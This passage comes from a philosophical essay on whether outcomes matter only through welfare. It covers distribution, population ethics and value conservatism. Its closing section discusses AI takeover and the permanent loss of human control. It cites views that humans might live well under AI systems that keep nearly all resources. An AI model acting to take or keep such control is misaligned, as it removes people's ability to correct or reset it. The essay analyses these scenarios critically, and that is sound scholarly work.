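World B scores only slightly below today's world on the square-root version. If the nine were at 6.2 instead of 6, the sum would be slightly above today's. A steeper function would give more weight to the welfare of the woman at 0, but, as Parfit concedes, the view does not determine how steep the function should be.

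Risk causes prioritarians more trouble. Suppose all ten people are at 5, and a fair lottery will decide which of them drops to 0 while the others rise to 6. Everyone's expected welfare rises to 5.4. Yet the result is certain to be World B, whoever loses, and the square-root view ranks World B below today. If expected welfare determines how good the lottery is for each person, prioritarians have to say that the lottery is good for everyone beforehand but sure to make things worse. They can reject H3 or deny that the lottery is good for anyone. The second answer turns their view into one about how each person should treat risks to her own welfare. McCarthy notes that early discussions of the priority view mostly left out risk. He defends the idea behind the view but argues that the view itself fails.

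Egalitarians object to World B because nine people are better off than the tenth. Parfit calls those who think inequality is bad in itself telic egalitarians. Most telic egalitarians also think it is good for people to be better off, but they can't say in general how much inequality it takes to outweigh a gain of four points.

Parfit's main objection to telic egalitarians is about levelling down. Suppose some misfortune reduced the other nine people in World B to 0. Telic egalitarians would agree that this was a disaster, but they must also hold that it was in one way an improvement, because it removed the inequality. On their view, it would also be in one way better to blind everyone who can see. Many people find this absurd, since nobody would benefit.

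Someone can accept the objection and still think that an outcome can be better in some way without benefiting anybody. For example, they can think it better that people keep their promises even when this benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in levelling down. So someone who rejects Pareto indifference because of World A needn't side with the telic egalitarians here. The ten people in World A have at least lost something they might want back, whereas here nine people lose everything for the sake of equality.

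Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they think inequality is unjust only when somebody has acted wrongly. If an illness nobody could prevent had put the tenth woman at 0, they would have no complaint. Parfit tests both kinds of egalitarian with a divided world whose two halves don't know about each other. Half the people could be at 100 and half at 200, or everyone could be at 145. Deontic egalitarians have no grounds for preferring equality here, since nobody produced the difference. Prioritarians may prefer it, but only if they use a function that gives more priority to the worse off than the square root does, since the square root narrowly favours the unequal world.

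In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, rather than equality or priority for the worse off. If the threshold for having enough is 3, one person in World B falls short. If it is 5.5, nobody has enough today, but nine people do in World B. A sufficiency view that counts how many people fall short would then support World B even more readily than utilitarianism does.

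### One person's loss and other people's gains

A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation because she will be better off afterwards. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. The woman at 0 in World B has lost five points, and she does not benefit from the nine points her neighbours gained.

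Utilitarians can agree that her loss is uncompensated. They claim that the gains outweigh it, and they can claim this without treating humanity as one enormous person. Almost any policy is worse for someone, so Rawls also needs a way to decide between people. But his complaint does show that the operation case doesn't support summing welfare across people, because the same patient bears the pain and gets the benefit.

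Rawls's alternative was to arrange society for the benefit of its worst-off members. Applied to welfare, this is maximin, which ranks World B below today. Harsanyi says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utilitarians have to compare differences in utility between people, while maximin only requires comparing levels. We can therefore apply maximin to World B without knowing whether one woman's loss is bigger than nine small gains. But maximin also implies that no gain to the other nine could justify even a slight loss to her, so a change that raised them from 5 to 500 while she slipped to 4.9 would make the world worse.

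In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), one child sits in filth in a locked basement room while the rest of the city is happy. The citizens all know about the child, and they know that the city's happiness would end if anyone comforted the child. Most of them come to accept this, and a few leave.

Omelas is acceptable under Premise 3 if the city is happy enough. More surprisingly, it is also acceptable under the priority view if the city is big enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention 1 − *e*^(−*w*) as a function that gives priority to the worse off and also works when welfare *w* is negative. With this function, moving the child from 5 down to −5 is a loss of about 148, and raising a citizen from 5 to 6 is a gain of about 0.004. The gains of roughly 35,000 citizens would therefore outweigh the child's loss.

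The story doesn't test only our views about distribution, because the citizens also keep the child locked up and profit from it. A better test is a version in which an incurable disease makes one child in the city just as miserable and nobody benefits. People who find this version much less disturbing were objecting mainly to what the citizens do in the original, and someone who judges outcomes by welfare alone can share that objection.

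The psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism", refuses to add suffering across individuals. He calls his theory painism. *Speciesism and Painism* (Ryder 2023) counts every negative experience as pain, from agony to boredom, and measures its amount as roughly intensity times duration. Ryder thinks a combined total is meaningless because nobody experiences the combined pain of several people. He argues that we should measure how bad an event is by the pain of its "Maximum Sufferer", the individual who suffers most, so "one individual suffering agony matters more than a million suffering slightly."

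Ryder's ban on summing still allows some trade-offs. He would let someone cause slight and brief pain in one individual to relieve severe pain in another. He rules out causing severe pain without consent, and causing anyone pain to give someone else pleasure. According to *Speciesism, Painism and Happiness*, a Times Higher Education review of his book, Peter Singer, the best-known utilitarian defender of animals, disagrees with him at roughly this point.

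Ryder argues that the number of sufferers doesn't matter morally, because nobody feels two people's agony. That premise is true, but it doesn't show that agony in two people is no worse than agony in one. The argument is also a problem for his own formula, since nobody feels an hour of pain in a single instant. Moreover, he says that a doctor who has relieved the worst sufferer should go on to the next, and it is unclear why she should unless the second person's pain adds to what is wrong.

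Alistair Stewart, who rejected "AGI Omelas" in the debate week, is most sympathetic to painism. He says he has a higher bar for AGI going well for humans than many others, and he isn't sure that earlier technological advances went well for humans either. But a painist can't judge World B from the table, because the woman at 0 might be in agony for half her life and delighted for the rest, or she might feel very little.

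### More people with poorer lives

World C, with twenty people at welfare level 3, has higher total welfare than today's world, with ten people at 5, but lower average welfare. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle which measure to use, because it applies to a fixed population, where the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an EA Forum post, presents the theorem as a case for total utilitarianism, but it also quotes Harsanyi identifying social welfare with the arithmetical mean.

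He derived the mean from another argument, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. She would be at 5 today and at 3 in World C, so she prefers today. Some economists also give her a chance of being someone who never exists. If there are twenty possible people, today offers her a half chance of being at 5 and a half chance of not existing. If non-existence counts as 0, that is worth 2.5, and she prefers World C. Many philosophers would reject counting non-existence as 0, because someone who never exists has no welfare level.

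On the total view, a large enough number of lives barely worth living is always better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared ten billion people with a very high quality of life to a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. With the small numbers used here, 5,001 people at 0.01 have more total welfare than today's ten at 5. The priority view is worse in this respect. If we sum the square roots of welfare, 224 people at 0.01 are enough to outweigh today's ten.

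The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding people at −9 would improve a world where everyone is in torment at −10, because it would raise the average. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, the view also implies that whether it is good to have a happy child today depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson prefer to subtract a critical level, *c*, from each person's welfare before adding. Today then scores 10 × (5 − *c*) and World C scores 20 × (3 − *c*). They tie when *c* is 1, and today is better for any higher *c*. The drawback is that adding a person whose welfare is below the critical level makes the world worse, even if she is glad to be alive. With *c* at 2, adding thirteen people with welfare of 1 is worse than adding one person with welfare of −10.

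It is surprisingly hard to show that World C is worse than today. If we start with today's ten people at 5 and add ten more at 0.5, without affecting anyone else, that doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers have lives worth living. If we then bring all twenty to 3, the total rises from 55 to 60, the inequality disappears, and the worst-off gain a great deal. This looks like an improvement, but the result is World C. By repeating the two steps with newcomers closer and closer to 0, we arrive at the repugnant conclusion.

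Every way of blocking the argument has a drawback, and some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber and more than two dozen colleagues, who hold a range of views, agreed that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

The second step of the argument fails on person-affecting views. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, and coming into existence doesn't make anyone better off than she would have been. If today's ten people are among the twenty in World C, the newcomers' lives can't make up for what the ten have lost.

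The view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse fits the common thought that we have reason to make existing people happier but no reason to create happy people. Broome showed that this view is hard to defend. Suppose that adding a person with a welfare level of 5 is neither better nor worse than not adding her, and that the same is true of adding her at 6. If "neither better nor worse" means equally good, the two additions must be as good as each other. But adding her at 6 is better, because she is better off. Defenders therefore have to say that adding her is in some way incomparable with leaving her out. Most of them also want to say that it is bad to create someone whose life would be all suffering, so they have to explain why adding a miserable life makes the world worse if adding a happy one doesn't make it better.

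### When most of the people are different people

The non-identity problem arises for whole societies as well as for couples. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources, which makes life better for the next few centuries and then much worse. By then, the policy has changed who met whom, so the people who suffer from it would not have existed without it. Their lives are still worth living, so the simplest person-affecting view gives no reason to object on their behalf.

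On the same view, how we judge World C depends on who lives in it. If today's ten people are among its twenty, they have lost out, but if all twenty were born later as a result of the change, it is worse for nobody.

So "welfare has not fallen" can mean at least three things:

- Nobody is worse off than she was.
- The people who live later are, on average, as well off as the people who lived before.
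- There is as much welfare in total.

The first test applies only to people who live through the change. For later generations, we can only compare levels of welfare. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, whether or not they are the same people.

When population sizes differ, we have to choose between the second test and the third. If a population with an average welfare of 5 doubles, the average falls to 2.5 if the total stays the same, and the total doubles if the average stays the same. We therefore can't say that welfare is unchanged without choosing a test. This matters a good deal for judging farming, because the human population grew so much after farming spread.

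Eckerström Liedholm's phrase, humans ending up "at least as well off" as now, suggests the second test, average welfare, because we wouldn't normally say that a family had become better off by having more children, each of them poorer. On that reading, premise 3 should refer to the average, and World C goes badly. World B still goes well, because its average has risen from 5 to 5.4. Someone who thinks both worlds have gone badly can't support that view with either the total or the average.

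### Which of these views are still welfarist

| View | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Better than today | Better |
| Average | Better | Worse |
| Sum less a critical level of 2 | Better | Worse |
| Priority (sum of square roots) | Worse | Better |
| Maximin | Worse | Worse |
| Sufficiency (fewest people below 4) | Worse | Worse |
| Telic equality combined with total welfare | Depends on the weight of equality | Better |
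| Person-affecting | Depends on how gains and losses combine | Worse, if today's ten are in it |

All of these views are welfarist in the sense that matters for the separation claim. To apply them, we need to know how well off people are and sometimes who they are, but never who governs them or what their institutions are like. Telic egalitarianism is also welfarist in this sense, because inequality of welfare depends only on how well off people are. Painism is a related but narrower view, on which only the pain in people's lives matters.

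Other critics of adding up welfare depart from welfarism. Diamond does if fairness matters apart from its effect on the patients. Rawls does too, because his theory distributes liberties, opportunities and income rather than welfare, and gives the basic liberties priority. Deontic egalitarians make a claim about how people should act, so they can accept or reject welfarism about outcomes.

World A contains the same ten people at 5 as today, so every view in the table ranks it level with today. Someone who rejects premise 3 because of the woman at 0 or the twenty poorer lives has shown that the separation claim should not refer only to *total* welfare. She can replace the total with another measure and still hold that structure matters only through its effects on people's lives. If she thinks the AI's rule makes World A worse than today, she can't justify that by appealing to distribution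 or population.

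## The value of keeping what already exists

In World D, the welfare of all ten people rises from 5 to 6, so neither distribution nor population gives a reason to object. Someone may still object that these people's old languages, towns, trades and institutions are gone, and so deny premise 2.

She needn't think World D is worse than today overall, because a gain of ten points may make up for what was lost. To test whether the loss counts at all, suppose the same replacements happen but everyone stays at 5. Pareto indifference implies that this version of World D is exactly as good as today. Anyone who thinks it is even slightly worse has to reject Pareto indifference, and the separation claim with it.

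### Cohen's three reasons

The best-known defence of her view comes from the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them, a position now called value conservatism. One of his examples was All Souls, his Oxford college, which he thought could reasonably keep some of its old traditions even if changing them would bring it closer to the standards of a modern research university.

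Cohen had three reasons for the bias. First, something can matter as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. A collector doesn't cherish her Tintoretto if she would happily exchange it for a slightly better Picasso, because she then values it only for the beauty it contains. Second, something can matter to a person because of its relation to her, whatever its merits. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. Third, he thought that we should accept some things as given. He found the wish to master everything repugnant and, at the limit, insane, and he imagined a man who gradually replaces his flesh with artificial parts.

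Most of the essay is about the first reason. It also matters most for World D, because it doesn't depend on anybody missing the old languages.

- C1: Anything that has value of its own is worth cherishing.
- C2: If a thing is worth cherishing, we have some reason to regret its destruction as such.
- C3: Someone who cares only about how much value there is has no reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing, provided that something at least as valuable takes its place.

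Cohen concludes that caring only about the amount of value must be the wrong way to care about valuable things, and that we are right to be biased towards those that already exist.

The argument's weak point is its move from regret at losing something to a bias toward keeping it. A woman who leaves a job she loves for a better one may regret it for years without thinking she should have stayed. People can also care about particular things without much wanting to keep them. Samuel Scheffler's example is Jill, a painter who cares about the pictures she is going to paint, and not about the total amount of art in the world, but has no special interest in preserving art. Quigley (2024) notes in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that such a painter might even destroy one of her own works to make a new one she knows will be worse.

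Scheffler's own account, in *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), bases the bias on what it is to value something. A man who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable and feel nothing when it closes, whereas someone who has gone there for years will be hurt. According to Scheffler, valuing a thing involves being vulnerable to this hurt and wanting the thing to survive. Nobody can be attached in this way to something that has never existed, because nobody is acquainted with it. This explains why the ten people in World D may resist the change when it comes. They know and love their old languages and can't yet love the new ones. But an explanation of how people value things doesn't show that a world is worse for losing what they valued, apart from the hurt to them.

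### Injustice and other limits

Cohen didn't extend the bias to injustice. He wanted to conserve what was valuable, and injustice has no value, so a socialist can consistently want to abolish inherited privilege and keep the old colleges. In practice, injustice may be hard to separate from what is valuable. If a guild has preserved a fine craft by admitting only the sons of its members, opening the guild to everyone may change the craft. Cohen could still favour opening it, but he would have to accept losing some of what he wanted to conserve.

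Quigley finds it odd to define conservatism so that it covers only good things. In his view, someone who clings to an unjust law is clearly being conservative, but indefensibly so. People may also become attached to a way of life that was innocent when they adopted it. His example is suburban housing, which may turn out to be bad for the climate and for a fair distribution of resources. He thinks losing it harms the residents even if justice requires the loss.

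The bias has limits even where there is no injustice. Cohen admitted that conservatism is expensive, since keeping a valuable thing can mean giving up the chance of a better one, and he thought that the price could be too high. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes Cohen's essay, turns this into a formula. If an existing thing has a value of *x* and the bias in its favour is worth Δ(*x*), then something with a value of *y* should replace it only if

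*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the old quarter of a town has a value of 10, apart from anyone's welfare, and the bias toward keeping what exists adds 3. A new quarter with a value of 12 shouldn't replace it, but one with a value of 14 should.

Hardly anyone has said how strong the bias should be. Quigley mentions treating familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are, and calls a conservative who multiplies by 3 extreme, but he offers these figures only as illustrations. Without a rough idea of how strong the bias should be, a conservative can't say whether raising everyone from 5 to 6 is enough to justify the change. She may agree with a welfarist that World D has gone well, and disagree only about the version in which everyone stays at 5.

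### The reversal test

People may simply like what they are used to. According to *Against Conservatism About Value*, a critic's blog post, value conservatism turns this tendency into a theory. Psychologists call the tendency status quo bias, and De Brigard attributed people's answers about the experience machine to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) look for it in moral judgements.

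In one experiment, researchers gave students who had filled in a questionnaire either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, chosen at random. They then offered everyone a swap, but about 90% of the students kept what they had. Other researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable supply. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable supply and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

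Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become fond of their mugs, which needn't be irrational. They are concerned with the mistake of judging an option to be better because it is the status quo, and they propose the reversal test to detect it. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make everyone more intelligent.

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
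2. We ask her whether it would be good to lower it instead.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to the view that today's level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
4. Human intelligence could have been at any of a wide range of levels, and very few of them can be best in this way. It would be surprising if ours happened to be one of the few.
5. She therefore owes us an explanation. If she has none, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

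People can have good, unbiased reasons to oppose a change. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so making everyone four inches taller would be disruptive and have no obvious benefits. Bostrom and Ord think intelligence is different, because the disruption from changing it would be temporary and the benefits permanent.

They add a double reversal test because such drawbacks are hard to weigh. In it, a poison that nobody can remove has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. Intelligence will then rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes, but it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. The result will be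 the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned. Anyone who approves of taking the therapy and of letting intelligence rise afterwards therefore has a strong reason to approve of the therapy even without the poison. She can't easily object by citing risks or the difficulties of adjustment, because she should already have considered them when she decided against adding more poison.

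We can apply the simple test to something more like World D, such as a town that replaces 1% of its buildings every year. A resident who thinks both 2% and 0.5% would be worse needs to explain why 1% is best. If she would prefer 0.5%, she passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say that Michael Sandel may pass in a similar way when he objects to genetic enhancement, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they already have.

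But Cohen's view isn't about the best level of anything, whereas the tests apply to changes in a continuous parameter. One language isn't a higher or lower setting of another. The double test has the same limitation. Suppose a flood makes the old quarter of the town uninhabitable for years, and the residents build a new quarter. When the water goes down, it would be silly to demolish the new quarter just to return the town to its former size. By the reasoning of the double test, a larger town would have been good all along. Cohen could agree, because the old quarter is still standing. He would object to knocking it down to make room for the new one, and the flood example gives no evidence against that objection.

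Cohen mentioned the reversal test in a footnote, and thought that caveats near the beginning of Bostrom and Ord's article meant it could not be used against him. In those caveats, Bostrom and Ord explain that they ask only whether enhancement would have good consequences, and leave open whether other moral constraints apply. This helps Cohen if his conservatism is about what we may do. If he also thinks that World D, with everyone at 5, would be a worse outcome, he is making the kind of judgement they wanted to test, and has to rely on the point about parameters.

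### Whether the bias is a mistake

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias can be fully rational. He uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is a good one. In 1985, for example, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with New Coke, which had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected because they didn't want to lose the old drink, not because they disliked the taste of the new one.

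Nebel suggests that a reason to prefer something may exist only while that thing is the status quo, though he doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason. If it is rational to be biased towards valuable things that already exist, people have a reason to keep an old language that would not have been a reason to invent it. This gives a conservative an answer to the reversal test, because she can explain why she opposes change in either direction, provided that each change would destroy something valuable.

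Nebel also argues that people who think our reasons come from our preferences can't plausibly condemn the bias. They might require that a preference remain once the person is fully informed, but someone could know all about both languages and still prefer the old one. They could also require her to choose without knowing which language already exists, but that would guarantee the result they wanted without showing that her preference was irrational.

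Nebel's reply to Bostrom and Ord is fair, since they claimed only to shift the burden of explanation. But it doesn't show that the explanation is true, because critics deny that existing things give us these special reasons. The experiments also remain awkward for Cohen. If most electricity customers prefer whichever supply they have, we should expect people to feel that existing things are special whether or not they are. That feeling is therefore poor evidence for Cohen's view, which depends heavily on how people react to examples.

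### Where the extra value might come from

Perhaps Cohen's examples don't require a bias, because the old things are more valuable than they seem. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a thing's history can make it valuable for its own sake. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is a plausible example. Picasso's *Guernica* likewise connects us to his genius, and perhaps to the Spanish Civil War, in a way that a reproduction doesn't. If the traditions of All Souls have this kind of value and also help its members' morale, someone who wants as much value as possible may have reason to keep them.

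This explanation removes the bias but still counts against the separation claim. If historical significance makes an outcome better apart from anyone's welfare, the version of World D with everyone at 5 may well be worse than today. A welfarist has to reply that Lincoln's pen matters only because of what it does for the people who see or know about it. Sass restricts the explanation to things that people have broadly shared reasons to preserve, so it may cover a lost language or cathedral but not an ordinary street. The new things will also acquire their own history, which may eventually make up for some of the loss.

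Sass thinks the explanation misses something too. He compares an old building, valuable for its history, beauty and cultural importance, with a possible new one that would be just as valuable because it would make a convenient office. It seems fitting to regret destroying the old building more than failing to build the new one. If our reason to keep the old building is stronger than its value suggests, we could have more reason to keep it even if the new one were very slightly more valuable. A critic may answer that people who react this way don't really believe the two are equally valuable.

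Sass suggests that the stronger reason may come from respect for a cultural heritage, or from the virtue of relating to it in the right way. He adds that we might have stronger reason to preserve the burial sites of a living indigenous culture than those of one that vanished long ago. On this account, demolishing the old building could be wrong even though the outcome was slightly better. This doesn't contradict the separation claim, because it isn't an objection to the outcome.

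*Warrants to conserve* (2021) presents a simpler view, on which certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value it has because of them, directly warrant conserving it. For example, the beauty of an old bridge might be a reason to conserve that bridge, and not just a reason to want beautiful bridges. This view doesn't need to appeal to the status quo. By itself, it doesn't challenge the separation claim, because someone who judges outcomes only by welfare can still accept that people have reasons to conserve things. It would challenge the claim only if the bridge's beauty also made the world better apart from its effect on anyone's life.

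In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) looks for a case about outcomes because he thinks Cohen's examples fit ordinary theories of value just as well. He compares two histories in which time has no beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until some moment, when it ceases to exist. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both. To exclude self-interest, we can imagine that the person choosing between them will live alongside the thing for her whole conscious life either way. In the first history, it disappears just after she loses consciousness for ever, and in the second, it appears just before she becomes conscious.

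Someone who prefers the history without the destruction, even though everyone's welfare is the same in both, resists the separation claim. But the preference is rather faint. Quigley doubts that we would have any reason to question the sanity of a person who saw no difference between the histories, although Cohen thought that everyone sane was conservative to some extent. Someone could also prefer the second history because it contains an improvement where the first contains a decline. That preference wouldn't count against World D, in which everyone's life improves.

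Nebel proposes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022) that some things matter for their own sakes, much as people do, and that we have reason to preserve them when this is good for them. He is inclined to include ecosystems and works of art. If languages were included too, replacing a language could be bad for it without being bad for any of its speakers. Someone who believed this could reject the separation claim as an account of whether the world had gone well and still accept premise 2, which concerns only how good the world is for humans. But it is hard to understand what could be good or bad for a language.

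### The pain of losing things

On Quigley's more ordinary explanation, people put time and attention into the things around them and come to rely on them, so losing those things is painful. This is a reason to favour something a person is attached to over something that means nothing to anyone yet. It applies to Cohen's eraser as well as to a cathedral, and can even apply to things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing her dream home, it would be better to build her that home than a slightly better house she has never thought about.

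The explanation leaves open whether we should try to become less attached to things. Quigley answers with Cohen's idea of accepting the given, which he connects with contentment. A man who is always ready to leave his wife for somebody slightly better is unlikely to be happy, even if he keeps finding somebody better. Comparing all the alternatives and then deciding to stay for the sake of his contentment would not help him much either, because much of the benefit comes from not making the comparisons.

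Quigley sees no conflict between conservatism and maximising value, because the pain of losing things and the benefits of being attached to them are among the things to weigh. For the same reason, his main argument doesn't count against the separation claim. If the ten people in World D grieve for their old languages, their welfare level of 6 already reflects that grief, and perhaps they would have been at 6.5 without it. As with autonomy, a critic who accepts the 6 can't then subtract half a point for grief. If she suspects that people who estimate welfare tend to overlook grief, she is disputing the figure.

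He allows that accepting the given could be good in itself, as a virtue lacking in people who would overturn anything for a small gain. A world full of such people might then be worse than its welfare suggests, much as Ross thought a world of vicious people would be. But their character would make it worse, not the loss of their languages. The ten people in World D need not have shown this fault if they gave up the old languages reluctantly or drifted into new ones without noticing.

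### Having reason to refuse and ending up worse off

Parents would not exchange their daughter for a happier child, and they would be right not to. It doesn't follow that the world would have been worse if the happier child had been born instead. Similarly, people may have had good reason to refuse the changes that led to World D even if World D is no worse than today's world. The separation claim is compatible with such a refusal because it is only about outcomes.

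Cohen seems to have meant his bias toward existing things as a claim about how good outcomes are. Bader reads him this way too, but observes that he often writes as if existing things had a status that we must respect. The claim about value creates a problem once a replacement exists. While the old quarter of the town stands, it is worth 13, which is its value of 10 plus 3 for existing, so replacing it with a new quarter worth 12 looks like a loss. Once the new quarter stands, it also has extra value for existing. If that is also 3, the town has exchanged 13 for 15. The residents should then have dreaded the change beforehand and should be glad of it now, although they have learned nothing new.

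The bias can also make mistakes permanent. If the town could have built a quarter with a value of 14, it should have, because 14 is more than 13. Suppose it wrongly built the one with a value of 12 instead. That quarter now counts for 15, so the town should no longer replace it with the better design.

A further problem is that if existing good things have extra value, we might expect existing bad things to have extra disvalue. An ugly building worth −10 would then count as −13, so we should replace it with a worse one worth −12. Once built, that one would count as −15, so we should replace it with one worth −14. Each replacement would look like an improvement while the town kept getting uglier. Cohen's view avoids this because it covers only valuable things, but Bader asks what justifies treating good and bad things so differently. He thinks Cohen would do better to say that existing things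 have a status we must respect than to give them extra value.

If whatever exists has extra value, the old languages have that value today and the new ones have it in World D, so that value gives no reason to rank one world below the other. To show that World D is worse when everyone's welfare is at 5, a conservative needs something that the new languages lack even once they exist. Historical significance might be enough, and so might the badness of destruction itself, if O'Brien's case persuades her.

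She would then face the objection that welfarists raise about World A, because on her view a change that benefits all ten people could still make the world worse if the gain were small enough. With World A, she could reply that the ten might want to govern themselves again. But she can't claim to speak for the ten in World D if they have come to prefer their new languages.

### People born into the new world

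A generation later, many people in World D have never known anything else. They love the new languages and towns, and might be as unwilling to give them up as their grandparents were to give up the old ones.

Cohen accepted that his view favours keeping a new thing, once it exists, over restoring the old one. He could therefore advise the grandparents to keep the old languages and the grandchildren to keep the new ones. This is consistent because people at different times have different things to lose. An English speaker in 1066 had reason to regret what the Norman Conquest would do to his language, but hardly anyone now would give up modern English to bring back Old English. However, we can't tell from this advice whether World D is better or worse than what it replaced.

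It also matters whether anyone could have prevented the change. Bader explains that Cohen also applied the bias to future things that will exist whatever we decide. If the new languages were certain to replace the old, the bias would apply equally to both and give no reason to regret the replacement.

Many conservatives want to restore things as well as keep them. Nebel imagines that All Souls has changed radically, even becoming a Christian rock record label, and that Cohen could restore the old college by pressing a button. As Quigley points out, wanting to press it may show only that the old college was more valuable. But he thinks a conservative would want the old college back even if the change had made it very slightly better, because people remain attached to what they have lost. Their attachment usually fades while others become attached to the replacement, so the case for restoring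 the college weakens with time, and it disappears if nobody remembers the old college and the students love the new one. This reasoning gives weight to people's attachments whenever those people live, but a welfarist can do that too.

A conservative may still think that the grandchildren have lost something, such as the ability to read the old poetry, even if they don't miss it. An objective list theorist could count this as a loss of welfare, in which case the grandchildren's welfare level of 6 already accounts for it. If the conservative means that losing the language is bad apart from any benefit people could have got from it, the grandchildren can agree that something valuable has gone and still be glad the change happened, since many of them would never have been born without it.

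## Loss of human control when lives stay good

World A keeps all the languages, towns and trades that World D replaces, and everyone's welfare is still at 5. Someone who thinks World A is worse than today will probably say that its people have lost their power to an AI that nobody can remove. But people can lose power in several ways, and some of them would lower the welfare figures.

### Three ways of losing power

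In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Someone has power over you if she can get you to do things you wouldn't otherwise do. Such power needn't be objectionable. In an example Bales borrows from Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but does so with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

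| Form of disempowerment | Can everyone's welfare stay at 5? | Does it occur in World A? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Yes, unless freedom from domination is itself part of welfare | Yes, if the AI's power is illegitimate |
| Incapacitation | Only if somebody else provides good lives, and a good life needn't be one's own work | Not necessarily |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes | Yes |

Incapacitation is the form of lost control that is hardest to combine with unchanged welfare. An AI could look after people who were unable to feed themselves or settle a quarrel without it. A hedonist could still rate their welfare at 5, though an objective list theorist who counts autonomy as part of welfare might not.

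It is less clear whether the AI dominates anyone, because Bales mostly stays neutral about what makes power illegitimate. If all ten people chose the AI in an honest vote, its position looks like the coach's. But a player who loses confidence in the coach can leave the team, while the people in World A can't take back their votes, and anyone born there later never had one.

People can be disenfranchised and still have very good lives. Bales imagines humans running a flourishing civilisation on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether the situation is bad.

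He also mostly sets aside how bad each of the three forms is. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control to an AI is different from a democracy losing it. In a mixed civilisation where AI systems had moral status and outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have more influence, though that wouldn't mean people should have created them.

### Prosperous and powerless

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. By its definition, humans could be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and materially prosperous. They would have to lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough if people can still challenge those decisions and change the arrangement.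 World A seems to meet both conditions. The paper acknowledges, though, that calling such an outcome existential involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. An AI that carried out people's present wishes perfectly, but could not be persuaded to adopt new ones, would therefore have taken control from them.

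Some writers expect humans to live well even after losing control. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AI systems that cared even slightly about human welfare could give people a good quality of life with very modest resources, while keeping nearly everything else in the universe for themselves. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complained that "disempowerment" can mean two very different things. Humans might live very well on less than 1% of the world's income, or AI systems might keep them poor and oppressed. The commenter thought the first outcome was acceptable and more likely.

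*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that almost no individual has any influence over civilisation now, so most people might hardly notice if humanity as a whole lost it. This is a fair point about individuals. If ten million people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one particular vote decides the result is about 1 in 4,000, and it is far smaller if one side is clearly ahead. World A makes the loss look larger than it would be for most citizens, because each of its ten people had a substantial say before the AI took over. However, ten million voters can still remove a government together, and they would lose that power.

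### Why Sparrow thinks a kind ruler is still a master

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever got control, we would survive only as long as they allowed it and, with luck, they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain) therefore want to make sure it is friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, because people would not be free.

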